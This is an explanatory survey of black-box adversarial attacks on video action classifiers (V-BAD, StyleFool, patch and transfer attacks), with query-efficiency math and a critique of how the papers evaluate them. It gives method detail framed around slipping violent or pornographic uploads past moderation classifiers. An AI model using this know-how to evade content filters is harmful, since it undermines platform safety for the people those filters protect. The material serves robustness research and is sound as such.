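# Black-box attacks on video action classifiers with style transfer and patches

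## Video classifiers, black-box access and how attacks are scored

A video action classifier is a program that names the activity in a clip, such as archery, a haircut or playing the cello. Modern classifiers are neural networks, and a deliberate change to a clip can make them return the wrong label even though a human viewer can still plainly recognize the activity. Researchers call this an adversarial attack and the targeted classifier the victim model. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the victim's weights or gradients (the derivatives that show how each input value changes the output). The attacker therefore works by trial and error, submitting a clip, reading the answer, altering the clip and submitting it again. Each submission is called a query. The number of queries is the attacker's main constraint, because the owner of a service can charge for them, cap them or notice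 them.

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) introduced V-BAD, the first black-box attack on video classifiers, which spreads faint noise over every frame. Many later attacks make changes that a viewer can see. Style transfer redraws a clip with the colors and textures of a second image while keeping the clip's content. A patch is a visible change confined to a small area of the frame. Some recent attacks combine the two by pasting in a small logo recolored by style transfer.

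### From a video file to a label

The network receives a clip as an array of numbers with four dimensions, T × H × W × C, which stand for frames, height, width and color channels. In principle, an attacker can change any of these numbers. A clip of 16 frames at 112 × 112 pixels, with red, green and blue values for each pixel, has 602,112 of them. A clip of 32 frames at 224 × 224 pixels has about 4.8 million, compared with about 150,000 for a single image of that size.

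*VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026), an open-source testbed for attacks on video classifiers, describes how a classifier labels a video. Software decodes the file into frames, samples some of them as clips, then resizes, crops and rescales the frames to suit the network. The network computes one raw score per class for each clip, and a last step combines the clips' scores into one label for the video. Most classifiers turn raw scores z into confidences with the softmax function, which gives class k the value exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j. The values are positive and add up to one. The class with the largest value is the label, and that value is the confidence, written p(y|x) for label y and clip x.

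*Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks* (Tran, Bourdev and colleagues, 2014) labels a whole video by averaging the network's predictions over ten clips taken from it at random. Most attack experiments skip this averaging and score a single snippet, 16 frames long in many papers and 32 or 64 in V-BAD. Sixteen consecutive frames last 0.64 seconds at 25 frames per second, so a reported success is usually a wrong label for at most a second or two of video. The label of a longer video might not change.

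### The usual victims and datasets

Researchers repeatedly attack two networks. One is C3D, built by Tran and colleagues. An ordinary image network slides small filters over the height and width of a picture. C3D's filters are 3×3×3, so they also span three frames and can respond to motion as well as texture. The network has eight layers of these filters, takes 16 frames of 112 by 112 pixels, and ends in a softmax. Its designers compared filters spanning different numbers of frames, and those spanning only one did clearly worst.

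*Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?* (Carreira and Zisserman, 2017) introduced I3D, a video classifier made by "inflating" a successful image classifier. Carreira and Zisserman turned each N×N filter into an N×N×N filter by copying its weights N times along the time axis and dividing them by N, so that a video of one frozen picture produces the same response as the picture did. They also trained a second copy of the network on optical flow, an estimate of how each pixel moves from one frame to the next, and averaged the two copies' predictions. Not every attack paper uses both copies, and the V-BAD experiments, for example, attacked only the one that takes color frames.

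Video transformers, which include many of the most accurate recent classifiers, use attention instead of a sliding filter. They cut the clip into small blocks and turn each block into a vector, and attention then updates every vector with a weighted mix of the others. In the plain version, a corner of the first frame can influence the middle of the last frame within a single layer, whereas in C3D that influence has to spread layer by layer. Some designs save computation by limiting attention to nearby blocks or by handling space and time separately. Plinskiy and colleagues include several transformers among their 30 classifiers, but the papers that introduced the style and patch attacks relied mostly on C3D, I3D and other convolutional networks.

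The training and test clips come from a few public datasets. *UCF101* (Soomro, Zamir and Shah, 2012) describes the dataset of the same name, which nearly every attack paper uses, and gives the size of the smaller HMDB-51. The counts for the two Kinetics datasets come from *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700 Human Action Dataset* (Carreira, Noland and colleagues, 2019).

| Dataset | Action classes | Clips | Where the clips come from |
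|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | 101 | 13,320 | YouTube |
| HMDB-51 | 51 | 6,766 (attack papers give 6,849) | Films, YouTube, other web video |
| Kinetics-400 | 400 | 306,245 | YouTube |
| Kinetics-700 | 700 | 650,317 | YouTube |

Datasets with more classes generally make finer distinctions. For Kinetics-700, Carreira and colleagues replaced "picking fruit" with narrower classes such as "picking apples" and "picking blueberries". Unless the attacker has to produce a particular label, changing the prediction from "picking apples" to "picking blueberries" counts as much as changing it to "sumo wrestling".

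Victim models with the same architecture and dataset can also differ widely in accuracy. Carreira and Zisserman's I3D, pre-trained on Kinetics, reached 98.0% accuracy on UCF-101. In *Query-Efficient Video Adversarial Attack with Stylized Logo on Service Computing*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2024) attacked an I3D that was 61.7% accurate on the same dataset. An attack's results against one of these models are therefore only limited evidence of how it would perform against the other.

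### What the attacker wants and what the victim gives away

Content moderation motivates most of this work. *StyleFool* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), the first style-transfer attack on video classifiers, argues that platforms receive far more uploads than people can review, so a classifier has to screen them. Someone who wants to spread a violent or pornographic clip edits its pixels until the classifier labels it harmless. This setting suits a black-box attacker because the platform keeps its model secret, the attacker has time to experiment before uploading the clip, and the edit can be visible as long as viewers can still follow the clip. However, the experiments use classifiers that recognize actions such as archery and haircuts. None of the attack papers named here reports a test on a working moderation system, so the link to moderation is by analogy.

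Let f(x) be the victim model's label for clip x, y₀ the correct label and x_adv the altered clip. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, so that f(x_adv) ≠ y₀. A targeted attack succeeds only if f(x_adv) = y_t, where y_t is a label fixed in advance. The targeted version is the useful one for an uploader facing a filter with several forbidden classes, because an arbitrary wrong label might be another forbidden one. Targeted attacks also take far more queries. Against I3D on UCF-101, V-BAD needed an average of 3,642 queries for an untargeted success and 60,687 for a targeted one.

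The difficulty of a black-box attack depends heavily on what the victim model returns. In a score-based attack, the attacker gets a label with its confidence, and can therefore tell whether a small edit helped even when the label stays the same. V-BAD and StyleFool assume the victim returns only the top label and its confidence. This complicates a targeted attack, because the attacker wants to raise the target class's confidence but cannot see it until that class is the top label. Both attacks therefore start with a clip of the target class and move it step by step toward the clip the attacker wants to disguise (in StyleFool, toward a stylized version of it), keeping only steps that leave the target label on top.

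*LogoStyleFool* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), the first attack to use stylized logos, states the same assumption. But its targeted version scores each trial clip by log p(y_t|x), the logarithm of the victim's confidence in the target label, even when the victim gives the clip another label. A service that returned only its top label would not supply that number. Taken literally, the targeted results therefore require more access than the stated threat model allows.

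Label-only access is the hardest setting for an attacker because the victim model returns no confidence scores. An edit that moves the clip most of the way to the decision boundary (the set of inputs where the predicted label changes) gets the same response as a useless one. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Patch Attacks on Video Recognition*, argue that this is the realistic case, since confidence scores are becoming harder to obtain from models in security-critical use. In their tests, an earlier attack that disguises its patches as viewers' comments scrolling across the screen fooled C3D on 70.9% of UCF-101 clips with access to confidence scores and 59.4% with labels alone.

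Attacks also differ in how they may change the clip. A restricted perturbation keeps the difference between the altered and original clips within a fixed bound under some norm, ‖x_adv − x‖_p ≤ ε. In V-BAD, for example, no pixel value may change by more than 5% of its range. An unrestricted perturbation is a visible change meant to preserve the clip's meaning, such as a new color scheme or a logo in the corner. No single metric can confirm that the meaning is preserved, so researchers instead survey viewers or measure how much of the picture the change covers.

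Nearly all the style and patch attacks search for a new change to fool the victim model on each clip. The alternative is a universal perturbation, one pattern that the attacker computes once and adds to any clip. It needs no further search for each clip, so it can run on a live stream, where there is no time to search. However, Cao and colleagues note in the StyleFool paper that the universal attacks they surveyed worked only as untargeted attacks, while an attacker who makes a change for one clip can aim for a chosen label. Attacking each clip separately requires a new set of queries for every video.

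### Success, area and cost

The success rate, also called the fooling rate or attack success rate, is the share of correctly classified clips whose predicted label the attack changes within the query limit. Clips that the classifier already gets wrong do not count, because they would inflate the rate. Many of the experiments use 100 clips from a dataset, so one percentage point is one clip.

The usual limit is 300,000 queries per clip. The V-BAD team chose it because black-box attacks on images needed roughly that many, and the StyleFool, LogoStyleFool and later stylized-logo experiments kept it. This limit is generous, since using it up on one clip takes more than eight hours at ten queries per second. Jiang and colleagues set much lower limits for their label-only attack, 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 50,000 for targeted ones. The StyleFool paper says that a query-based attack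 will always succeed if queries are unlimited. That is probably too strong, since some attacks stop improving on a clip that still doesn't fool the classifier, but a success rate means little unless the query limit is reported with it.

For patches, another measure is the occluded area, the share of the picture that the patch covers. A square logo 24 pixels wide in a frame of 112 by 112 pixels covers 576 of 12,544 pixels, or 4.6%. If the logo appears in every frame, the occluded area of the whole clip is also 4.6%. Jiang and colleagues, whose label-only attack patches only selected frames, divide by the total area of all frames, so the same logo in half of the frames would count as 2.3%. A low figure can therefore mean that the patch is small or that it appears in only some frames. A patch that blinks on and off may be easier to notice than its area suggests, so some papers report temporal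 inconsistency.

The average number of queries is the measure that most easily misleads, because papers differ on which clips they average over. Suppose two attacks each try the same ten clips, with a limit of 300,000 queries per clip. Attack A flips two easy clips, after 1,000 and 3,000 queries, and reaches the limit on the other eight. Attack B flips the same two clips after the same numbers of queries, and the other eight after 40,000 each. Averaged over successes alone, A uses 2,000 queries and B uses 32,400, so A looks about sixteen times more efficient. But that average leaves out the eight clips on which A failed. Over all ten clips, A used about 2.4 million queries in total and B used 324,000.

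For V-BAD, Jiang and colleagues count only successful attacks in the average number of queries. In a comparison on 20 classes of UCF-101, a variant with fixed starting noise succeeded 70% of the time with 51,786 queries on average, and a variant with random starting noise succeeded 95% of the time with 107,499. Each failed run continued to the query limit, so leaving out failures makes the fixed variant look more efficient. If each failure is counted as 300,000 queries, the averages become roughly 126,000 for the fixed variant and 117,000 for the random one, so the random variant uses fewer queries.

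The targeted results in the LogoStyleFool paper contain a more extreme case. Against C3D on UCF-101, an attack that pastes in a semi-transparent watermark averaged 824 queries, compared with about 26,000 for the better version of LogoStyleFool. But the watermark attack succeeded on only 2% of the clips, while LogoStyleFool succeeded on 58%. Cao and colleagues point out the low success rate and explain that most of the watermark runs stopped improving long before the 300,000-query limit, so one cannot simply count them at the full limit. Tang and colleagues deal with the problem by marking a result as the best in its column only if the attack succeeds on more than half of the clips when targeted, or more than 80% when untargeted.

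Jiang and colleagues average queries over every clip for their label-only attack, which has the opposite effect. In their comparison, a random-search patch attack succeeded on about 4% of targeted clips and averaged 47,811 queries, close to the 50,000 limit. The same attack could have appeared to need few queries if the average had covered only successful clips.

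## How the time dimension changes the perturbation and its budget

A video clip contains many more values than a single image, which gives an attacker more to change but makes it harder to find out through queries which changes matter. The attacker has a budget for the size of the perturbation as well as for queries. For video, size can mean the change to any one value, the total change, the number of frames changed, the area changed or the flicker between frames. Most papers limit only one or two of these, so two attacks that both count as small can look quite different on screen.

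### Counting the change

V-BAD limits the largest change to any single value in a perturbation δ, written ‖δ‖∞. The usual measure of total change is the Euclidean length ‖δ‖₂, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If all d values change by ε, this length is ε√d. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a change of 0.05 to every value of a 224 by 224 image, which has 150,528 values, has length 19.4. The same change to a 16-frame clip at 112 by 112 pixels has twice that length, 38.8, because the clip has four times as many values (602,112). If the clip's total change also had to stay within 19.4, an attacker could change each value by only 0.025.

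A third measure, ‖δ‖₀, counts how many values change, regardless of how much each one changes. Patch attacks use it, or the closely related occluded area, because a patch may replace pixels completely. The table compares a few changes to the same 16-frame clip using these measures.

| Change | Values changed | Share of the clip's area | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 everywhere | 602,112 | 100% | 38.8 |
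| 0.05 everywhere in 3 frames | 112,896 | 18.8% | 16.8 |
| 0.5 in a 32 by 32 patch, all frames | 49,152 | 8.2% | 110.9 |
| 0.5 in a 32 by 32 patch, 3 frames | 9,216 | 1.5% | 48.0 |

The patch in the last row covers 1.5% of the clip and appears in only three frames, yet its Euclidean length is greater than that of faint noise over the whole clip, so which change is smaller depends on the measure used.

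### Estimating a gradient from queries

A black-box attacker has to estimate the gradient g, which points in the direction where a small change to the clip has the most effect. V-BAD and StyleFool use natural evolution strategies, which try random changes and average them, weighted by how well each one worked.

Let L(x) be a score that the attacker wants to lower, such as the logarithm of the victim's confidence in the correct label. The method replaces L(x) with its average over noisy copies of the clip, E[L(x + σδ)], where δ is random noise drawn from a standard normal distribution and σ is a small number. This average is an integral of L times the probability density of the noisy copies. Only the density depends on x, so the derivative falls on the density and not on L. The derivative of a density is the density times the derivative of its logarithm, which for Gaussian noise is δ/σ. The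 gradient of the average is therefore

(1/σ) · E[δ · L(x + σδ)],

and the attacker can estimate it from the victim's answers alone.

In practice the attacker tries each noise pattern together with its exact opposite. With m such pairs, the estimate is

ĝ = (1/2mσ) · Σ δᵢ · [L(x + σδᵢ) − L(x − σδᵢ)].

The subtraction cancels L(x), which both queries in a pair share and which would otherwise hide the small differences between them. For small σ, the bracket is close to 2σ(δᵢ·g), so each pair of queries estimates the gradient's component along one random direction.

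Random directions in a space with very many dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another, so the estimate is close to the projection of the gradient g onto the m directions tried, up to a constant factor. On average, this projection keeps a share m/d of g's squared length, so the cosine of the angle between the estimate and g is about √(m/d), where 1 would mean a perfect estimate and 0 a useless one. With 25 pairs, or 50 queries, the cosine for the whole clip is √(25/602,112), about 0.006. A 32 by 32 patch repeated in every frame has only 3,072 free values, so the same 25 pairs give a cosine of about 0.09. Reaching 0.09 for the whole clip would take 4,900 pairs, or 9,800 queries, for every step of the attack.

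That comparison overstates the patch's advantage. The 0.09 measures alignment with the gradient for the patch's own values, which may have little influence on the label. If the attacker picked k free directions at random, the smaller space would contain about k/d of the gradient's squared length, which exactly cancels the benefit of the better estimate. Reducing the number of free values helps only if the remaining ones hold more than their share of the gradient, or if the attacker may change them by more. A patch attacker usually benefits from the larger change.

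The poor gradient estimate for a full clip also slows the attack less than one might expect. A step that changes every value by ε has length ε√d, and its cosine with the gradient is roughly √(m/d). Their product is about ε√m, which doesn't depend on d. So if the loss were linear and the gradient equally long in both cases, 50 queries would allow about as much progress on the clip as on the image. This may partly explain why Jiang and colleagues could attack videos with about as many queries as image attacks needed.

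### V-BAD: starting from image classifiers

V-BAD uses ordinary image classifiers to reduce the number of free values. In each round, the attacker passes the clip's frames through three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The attacker then computes how to change each frame so that its internal features move toward random noise in an untargeted attack, or toward the features of a frame from the target class in a targeted one. The attacker keeps only the sign of each change, which gives a starting pattern of plus and minus ones.

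The attacker then divides every frame into an 8-by-8 grid of blocks and uses natural evolution strategies to estimate one weight per block, with 48 queries (24 pairs) per round. A 32-frame clip therefore has 2,048 weights to estimate instead of millions of pixel values. A large weight means the block's pattern matters, and a negative weight reverses the pattern. The attacker moves every pixel value a small fixed step in the direction given by the weighted pattern, trims any change beyond 0.05 and starts the next round from the altered clip.

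Jiang and colleagues compared these estimates with the true gradient on 50 UCF-101 videos. The starting pattern from the image networks had a cosine of −0.0003, so it pointed very slightly the wrong way. Block-by-block correction raised the cosine to 0.0047. A version that estimated every pixel separately reached 0.0030 with twice as many queries per round. If the frames were 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for I3D, the formula above gives 0.0032 for the pixel version, close to the measured value. It gives 0.0022 for 24 pairs in a randomly chosen space, so V-BAD's estimate is about twice as good as chance. The image networks seem to supply useful detail within each block even though they often get the block's overall sign wrong, an error the weights can correct.

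Tests of V-BAD's individual components support this reading. In the 20-class comparison, V-BAD needed 49,797 queries on average when it used all three image networks and 57,361 when it used one. The average rose to 77,881 when each group of values consisted of randomly scattered pixels instead of a compact block. All three variants succeeded on every clip, so their averages can be compared directly.

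V-BAD's advantage over the pixel version depends on the victim. In targeted attacks against I3D on UCF-101, V-BAD succeeded on 98.0% of clips and the pixel version on 96.0%, although V-BAD needed 42% fewer queries. Against a victim that runs an image network on each frame and combines the results with a recurrent network, V-BAD succeeded on 93.1% and the pixel version on 60.4%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that perturbations from image networks transfer better to a victim that contains a similar one, which seems plausible.

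### Perturbing only some frames and regions

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, tried to reduce the number of queries by leaving most of the clip unchanged. Their attack starts from the difference between the original clip and a clip of another class. Adding the whole difference to the original produces the other clip, so the label is wrong from the start. The attack then shrinks the change while keeping the label wrong.

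To find the frames that matter, the attacker restores one frame at a time and queries the victim model. If the model still assigns high confidence to the wrong label, changing that frame was unnecessary. The attacker ranks the frames this way and discards the unnecessary ones, as long as the average change per pixel stays under a set bound. The attacker also keeps only the salient part of each frame, the part that stands out from its surroundings, which a standard image-processing algorithm finds without any queries. Finally, the attacker adjusts the direction of the remaining change to minimize the distance from the original clip to the decision boundary, estimating the gradient from 20 random directions at each step.

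The median numbers of queries against C3D on UCF-101 were as follows.

| What the attack may change | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel of every frame | 17,998 | 207,945 |
| Selected frames | 16,292 | 313,229 |
| Salient regions of selected frames | 12,940 | 167,217 |

Choosing frames on its own reduced the number of queries by 9% in the untargeted attack but increased it by 51% in the targeted one. Wei and colleagues attribute the increase to the search for key frames, which took 39.75% of the targeted attack's queries. Even without that search, the attack would have used about 189,000 queries, so the saving would have been modest. Most of the benefit came from the salient regions, which took no queries to find.

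The savings also came with larger changes within the altered area. In the targeted attack, the average change there rose from 9.1 to 15.5 on a scale of 255. Wei and colleagues suggest that the salient parts of the original clip may have little to do with the target class, so the attack has to change them more. In a separate tuning test, the sparsest untargeted setting altered about 2.6 of the 16 frames, but the average change in the altered area was 8.0, compared with 3.8 in the densest setting.

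All these attacks have a success rate of 100%, but the method starts with a misclassified clip and has no stated query limit, so this is less impressive than it sounds. Cao and colleagues later ran the heuristic attack and V-BAD with a limit of 300,000 queries and a maximum change of 0.05. In targeted attacks on UCF-101, the heuristic attack succeeded on 60% of clips against C3D and 31% against I3D, while V-BAD succeeded on 85% and 99%, respectively. Cao and colleagues were promoting their own attack, StyleFool, but had no obvious reason to favor either rival over the other.

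The benefit of selecting frames is clearer when the aim is to cover less of the clip. In the label-only patch attack by Jiang and colleagues, it reduced the occluded area of targeted attacks against C3D on UCF-101 from 24.9% to 18.7%, with slightly fewer queries. Other attackers train a policy to choose the frames.

### Measuring flicker

None of the measures so far depends on the order of the frames. To capture flicker, researchers measure temporal inconsistency, or how much neighboring frames disagree once motion is accounted for, often as a warping error. For two neighboring frames, Cao and colleagues define it as

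E(xₜ, xₜ₊₁) = (1/HWC) · Oₜ₊₁ · ‖xₜ₊₁ − W(xₜ)‖².

Here W moves the pixels of frame t to where optical flow places them in frame t + 1. The mask O is applied to each pixel before the squares are summed, and it is 1 where the two frames can be compared and 0 where something has moved into or out of view. Averaging E over all pairs of neighboring frames gives one number for the clip. Some style-transfer attacks deliberately keep this error low, and some defenses use optical flow to look for inconsistent frames.

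Perturbations with the same largest change, Euclidean length and area can have different warping errors. For example, suppose noise of plus or minus 0.05 is added to every value in a clip of a motionless scene. If the noise is the same in every frame, it adds nothing to the warping error. If each frame has fresh random noise, half of the values differ by 0.1 from one frame to the next, and the error is 0.005. If the noise reverses its sign in every frame, the error is 0.01.

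Repeating a noise pattern across frames can still give a high error when the camera moves. The function W moves the noise along with the scene, but the actual noise stays fixed to the screen, so the error is about as high as for noise that is new in each frame. Unattacked clips also have some error, because the lighting changes and optical flow estimates are imperfect, so the useful measure is the increase in error over the original clip.

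### When repeating one perturbation helps

Using one perturbation in all T frames divides the number of free values by T. Whether this helps depends on how similar the gradients are across frames. Suppose every frame's part of the gradient has the same length, and let r be the average cosine between the parts for pairs of different frames. For the same number of queries, sharing the perturbation multiplies the gradient estimate's alignment with the full gradient by √(1 + (T − 1)r).

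For 16 frames, identical gradients (r = 1) make the estimate four times better, and r = 0.2 still makes it twice as good. With unrelated gradients (r = 0), repetition makes no difference. At r = −0.05, the gradients partly cancel and the alignment halves. Repeating one pattern across frames should therefore work better on a nearly static clip, or against a victim that relies on the appearance of single frames. It should work less well against a victim that responds mainly to differences between frames, because a fixed pattern on a still background creates no such differences.

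GEO-TRAP, the attack in *Adversarial Attacks on Black Box Video Classifiers* (Li, Aich and colleagues, 2021), draws one frame of random noise and then shifts, rotates, scales or skews it differently for each frame of the clip. Six numbers describe each transformation. For a clip of 16 frames at 112 by 112 pixels, the attacker draws 37,728 random numbers per trial, instead of the 602,112 needed for separate noise in every frame. Each trial uses new noise and new transformations, and the attack adds up the results, so the final perturbation can be more varied than a single pattern moving around the screen.

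Li and colleagues found that GEO-TRAP's gradient estimates aligned better with the true gradient than those of the methods they compared it with. In targeted attacks on Jester, a dataset of hand gestures, GEO-TRAP needed about 74% fewer queries than the best earlier attack and had a slightly higher success rate. That earlier attack shaped its noise with the optical flow of the original clip. GEO-TRAP's transformations are random and need not follow the clip's motion, so its advantage seems to come from linking the noise across frames rather than from matching the movement on screen.

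### Transfer attacks and the role of time

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes a perturbation on a model whose weights are available and then tries it on the victim model. Computing the perturbation requires no queries to the victim, but the attack works only if the two models share weaknesses.

Different video classifiers may not even rely on the same frames. In *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2022) blacked out one frame at a time in 400 Kinetics clips and ranked the frames by how much removing each one hurt the model's performance. The rank correlations were only 0.06 to 0.13 between classifiers of different designs, and 0.19 to 0.28 even between smaller and larger versions of the same design. An attacker therefore cannot expect to find a victim's key frames by studying another model, which helps explain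 why the heuristic attack has to use queries to find them.

Wei and colleagues make the perturbation less dependent on exact timing. The attacker shifts the clip by up to seven frames in either direction, computes a gradient for each of the 15 versions, shifts the gradients back and averages them, with more weight on small shifts. Adding this step to a standard ten-step attack raised the average success rate on unseen models from 40.6% to 63.5% on Kinetics-400 and from 33.6% to 44.8% on UCF-101. The perturbations could change each value by up to 16/255, or about 0.063. The researchers note that they did not make the perturbations consistent over time and that a defender might exploit this.

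*Breaking Temporal Consistency* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2023) aims to make neighboring video frames inconsistent. It computes a universal perturbation from photographs and an image classifier, without any video model. One part of the loss makes the altered picture's features differ from the original's, and the other makes the features of neighboring frames differ, since these are usually alike in real videos. The resulting perturbation is a sequence of 32 noise frames, repeated to fill the clip.

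On UCF-101, this perturbation fooled six unseen video classifiers 52.0% of the time on average, against 30.5% for a universal version of an earlier image-based attack. On Kinetics-400, the figures were 79.3% and 65.9%. The Kinetics result is harder to interpret than the UCF-101 result because Kim and colleagues count any misclassification of an altered clip as a success, and the Kinetics classifiers were only 71.4% accurate on clean clips, so some successes may be ordinary mistakes. Comparing neighboring frames appears to matter, because using the same computation for more random variations of each picture worked less well.

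Kim and colleagues also found that repeating a sequence of two noise frames worked about as well as using 32 different ones, so repetition did not weaken the attack as long as each frame differed from the next. They tested only sequences of 2 to 32 frames, so the results do not show how well a single fixed pattern would work. Measured by warping error, however, alternating between two frames is close to the most conspicuous choice.

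Recent transfer work extends both ideas to larger models. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) attacks video foundation models, general-purpose networks that others adapt to particular tasks. The attacker needs only the public network, not knowledge of the task. The method pushes the network's internal summary of the perturbed clip away from that of the original and adds a loss that disrupts consistency over time. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) takes nearly the opposite approach for models that use both sound and pictures. It reports that redundancy over time makes these models more robust to corruption, and directs the perturbation at the features that stay constant from frame to frame. Which approach works better probably depends on how the target model combines its frames.

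Other attacks target models that describe videos in words. *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs* (2025) uses an image model to disturb these models' spatial and temporal features. Its success rate rose with the limit on the perturbation and peaked at 32/255, but the main experiments use 16/255 because larger perturbations were too visible. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026) targets descriptions of driving scenes and measures success by how far the meaning of the text shifts, so its scores are not comparable with the share of labels flipped in an action classifier.

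### What frame sampling and averaging do to a perturbation

In an experiment on a single snippet, every altered frame reaches the network, but a deployed classifier may first discard most of a video's frames. Suppose an attacker alters 3 frames of a 64-frame video and the classifier picks 16 of the 64 at random. The chance that it picks none of the altered frames, leaving the attack with no effect, is (48 × 47 × 46)/(64 × 63 × 62), or about 42%. Perturbing every frame avoids this problem but means altering the whole clip.

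Regular sampling can also change how a pattern varies over time. If a classifier keeps every second frame, a pattern that alternates between two frames becomes static, because all the remaining frames carry the same half of it. Kim and colleagues showed that shifting their perturbation by one to eight frames made little difference, but changing the sampling rate, unlike shifting, may not preserve the alternation.

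An attacker who queries the whole system can adapt to a fixed frame-sampling rule, since the answers already reflect it. Random sampling is harder to deal with because natural evolution strategies depend on small differences between the answers to two queries. If the victim samples different frames for each query, that change can easily affect the answers more than the attacker's noise does. The attacker can average repeated queries, but that uses up the query budget.

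Averaging over clips weakens an attack further. Suppose a classifier averages its confidences over ten clips, each of which gives 0.9 to the correct label and 0.05 to some wrong label before the attack. A successful attack on a clip swaps the two numbers. If the attacker alters one clip, the averages are 0.815 for the correct label and 0.135 for the wrong one, so the video keeps its label. To change the label, the attacker has to alter six clips so that they all favor the same wrong label. If an untargeted attack pushes the six toward different labels, the correct label still averages 0.39 and no wrong one exceeds 0.135. Success rates for untargeted attacks on single clips are therefore weak evidence of success on whole videos, unless the attack pushes the clips toward a common label.

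Plinskiy and colleagues say that clip length, frame sampling and the way of combining clips can change a measured success rate. Across 19 classifiers on Kinetics-400, their average success rates for targeted attacks ranged from 49.5% to 76.9%. They suspect that how a model combines evidence over time explains more of this spread than whether it is a convolutional network or a transformer. But the 19 models also differ in size, training and accuracy, so a firmer test would vary only how one trained network samples and averages its frames.

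## Changing the style of the whole video or of chosen regions

Restyling changes every frame of a video in much the same way, so a classifier that samples only some frames can't skip the change as it could if an attacker altered only a few frames. The attacker can also compute the restyled clip privately with a public image network, so the largest part of the change takes few or no queries to the victim model. StyleFool restyles the whole picture and then uses queries to finish the attack. LocalStyleFool restyles only chosen regions. FeatureFool adds one pattern to every frame instead of using style transfer, and it doesn't query the victim model.

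### The four losses of video style transfer

*A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015) introduced neural style transfer. The method passes images through VGG, a network trained to recognize objects, and records the network's features. In each layer, every filter produces one channel, a grid showing how strongly the filter responds at each position. The method starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels until the noise image's features match a photograph's in content and a painting's in style.

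StyleFool extends this to video by minimizing a weighted sum of four losses. In the formulas below, xᵢ is frame i of the original clip, zᵢ is the same frame after stylization and s is the style image. Fₖ(z) is the table of features at layer k, with a row for each of the Cₖ channels and a column for each of the Mₖ positions.

The content loss compares the features of the two versions of a frame, position by position:

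L_content(xᵢ, zᵢ) = Σₖ (1/CₖMₖ) · ‖Fₖ(xᵢ) − Fₖ(zᵢ)‖².

Gatys and colleagues could rebuild a picture almost perfectly from the features of early layers. Later layers preserved the objects and their arrangement but not the exact pixels. StyleFool takes content from a single late layer, so colors and fine textures can change.

The style loss compares Gram matrices. For each pair of channels a and b, the Gram matrix Gₖ has one entry, the product of the two channels' responses added up over all positions p:

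Gₖ(z)ₐᵦ = Σₚ Fₖ(z)ₐₚ · Fₖ(z)ᵦₚ,

L_style(zᵢ, s) = Σₖ (1/Cₖ²) · ‖Gₖ(s) − Gₖ(zᵢ)‖².

StyleFool adds this up over five layers, from early to late, so that it covers both fine grain and larger patterns.

The smoothness loss, usually called total variation, penalizes differences between neighboring pixels at positions (u, v):

L_tv(zᵢ) = Σ [‖zᵢ(u, v) − zᵢ(u+1, v)‖² + ‖zᵢ(u, v) − zᵢ(u, v+1)‖²].

*Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution* (2016) used the same kind of term to keep stylized images free of speckle.

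The temporal loss, L_temporal(zᵢ, zᵢ₊₁), is the warping error E(zᵢ, zᵢ₊₁), now computed on neighboring frames of the stylized clip. It comes from *Artistic style transfer for videos* (Ruder, Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2016). If the optimization starts each frame from its own random noise, it renders the style differently each time, and the video flickers. Ruder and colleagues tested five animated scenes in the styles of six paintings, and stylizing the frames separately gave roughly ten times the error of their own methods.

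The whole clip then minimizes

L_total = Σᵢ (α·L_content + β·L_style + γ·L_tv) + λ·Σᵢ L_temporal.

Cao and colleagues set α to 10, γ to 0.001 and λ to 1,000. They set β to 50 for untargeted attacks and 75 for targeted ones, which pulls targeted clips further toward the style image. They chose these weights by a grid search on 25 UCF-101 clips with C3D, one of the two models attacked in the experiments. An attacker facing an unfamiliar model would have to make extra queries for such a search or assume that the same weights would work.

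### Why the style loss contains no layout

A small example layer has four positions and two channels, one that responds to orange and one that responds to vertical edges. The table shows the channels' responses before and after a shuffle that moves both channels' values together.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange, original | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Vertical edges, original | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
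| Orange, shuffled | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Vertical edges, shuffled | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the original, the entry for orange with itself is 1 + 4 + 0 + 1 = 6, the entry for edges with themselves is 0 + 1 + 9 + 1 = 11, and the entry for orange with edges is 0 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 3. The shuffle only reorders the terms in each sum, so the entries are still 6, 11 and 3, and the style loss between the two versions is zero. The content loss is (4 + 14)/8 = 2.25, because it compares the two versions position by position. The content loss therefore keeps the archer and the bow where they were.

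Shuffling only one channel changes the Gram matrix. If the edge values move and the orange values stay in place, the mixed entry becomes 3 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 4. So the matrix records which features occur together, such as orange with vertical edges, but not where in the picture they occur.

This applies to positions in the feature grid, not to pixels. A position in a late layer covers a large patch of the picture, so the style loss can still copy patterns as large as that patch, such as rows of bricks. Scrambling the pixels would destroy those patterns and change the matrix.

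In *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2017) treated the features at each position as one sample from a distribution. They proved that matching Gram matrices is the same as minimizing the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of distance between two distributions, with the kernel (u·v)². With that kernel, the measure depends only on average products of pairs of features, so two quite different distributions can still count as a perfect match. Simpler statistics are often enough. Matching only the average features gave comparable pictures, and matching each channel's mean and standard deviation gave reasonable ones.

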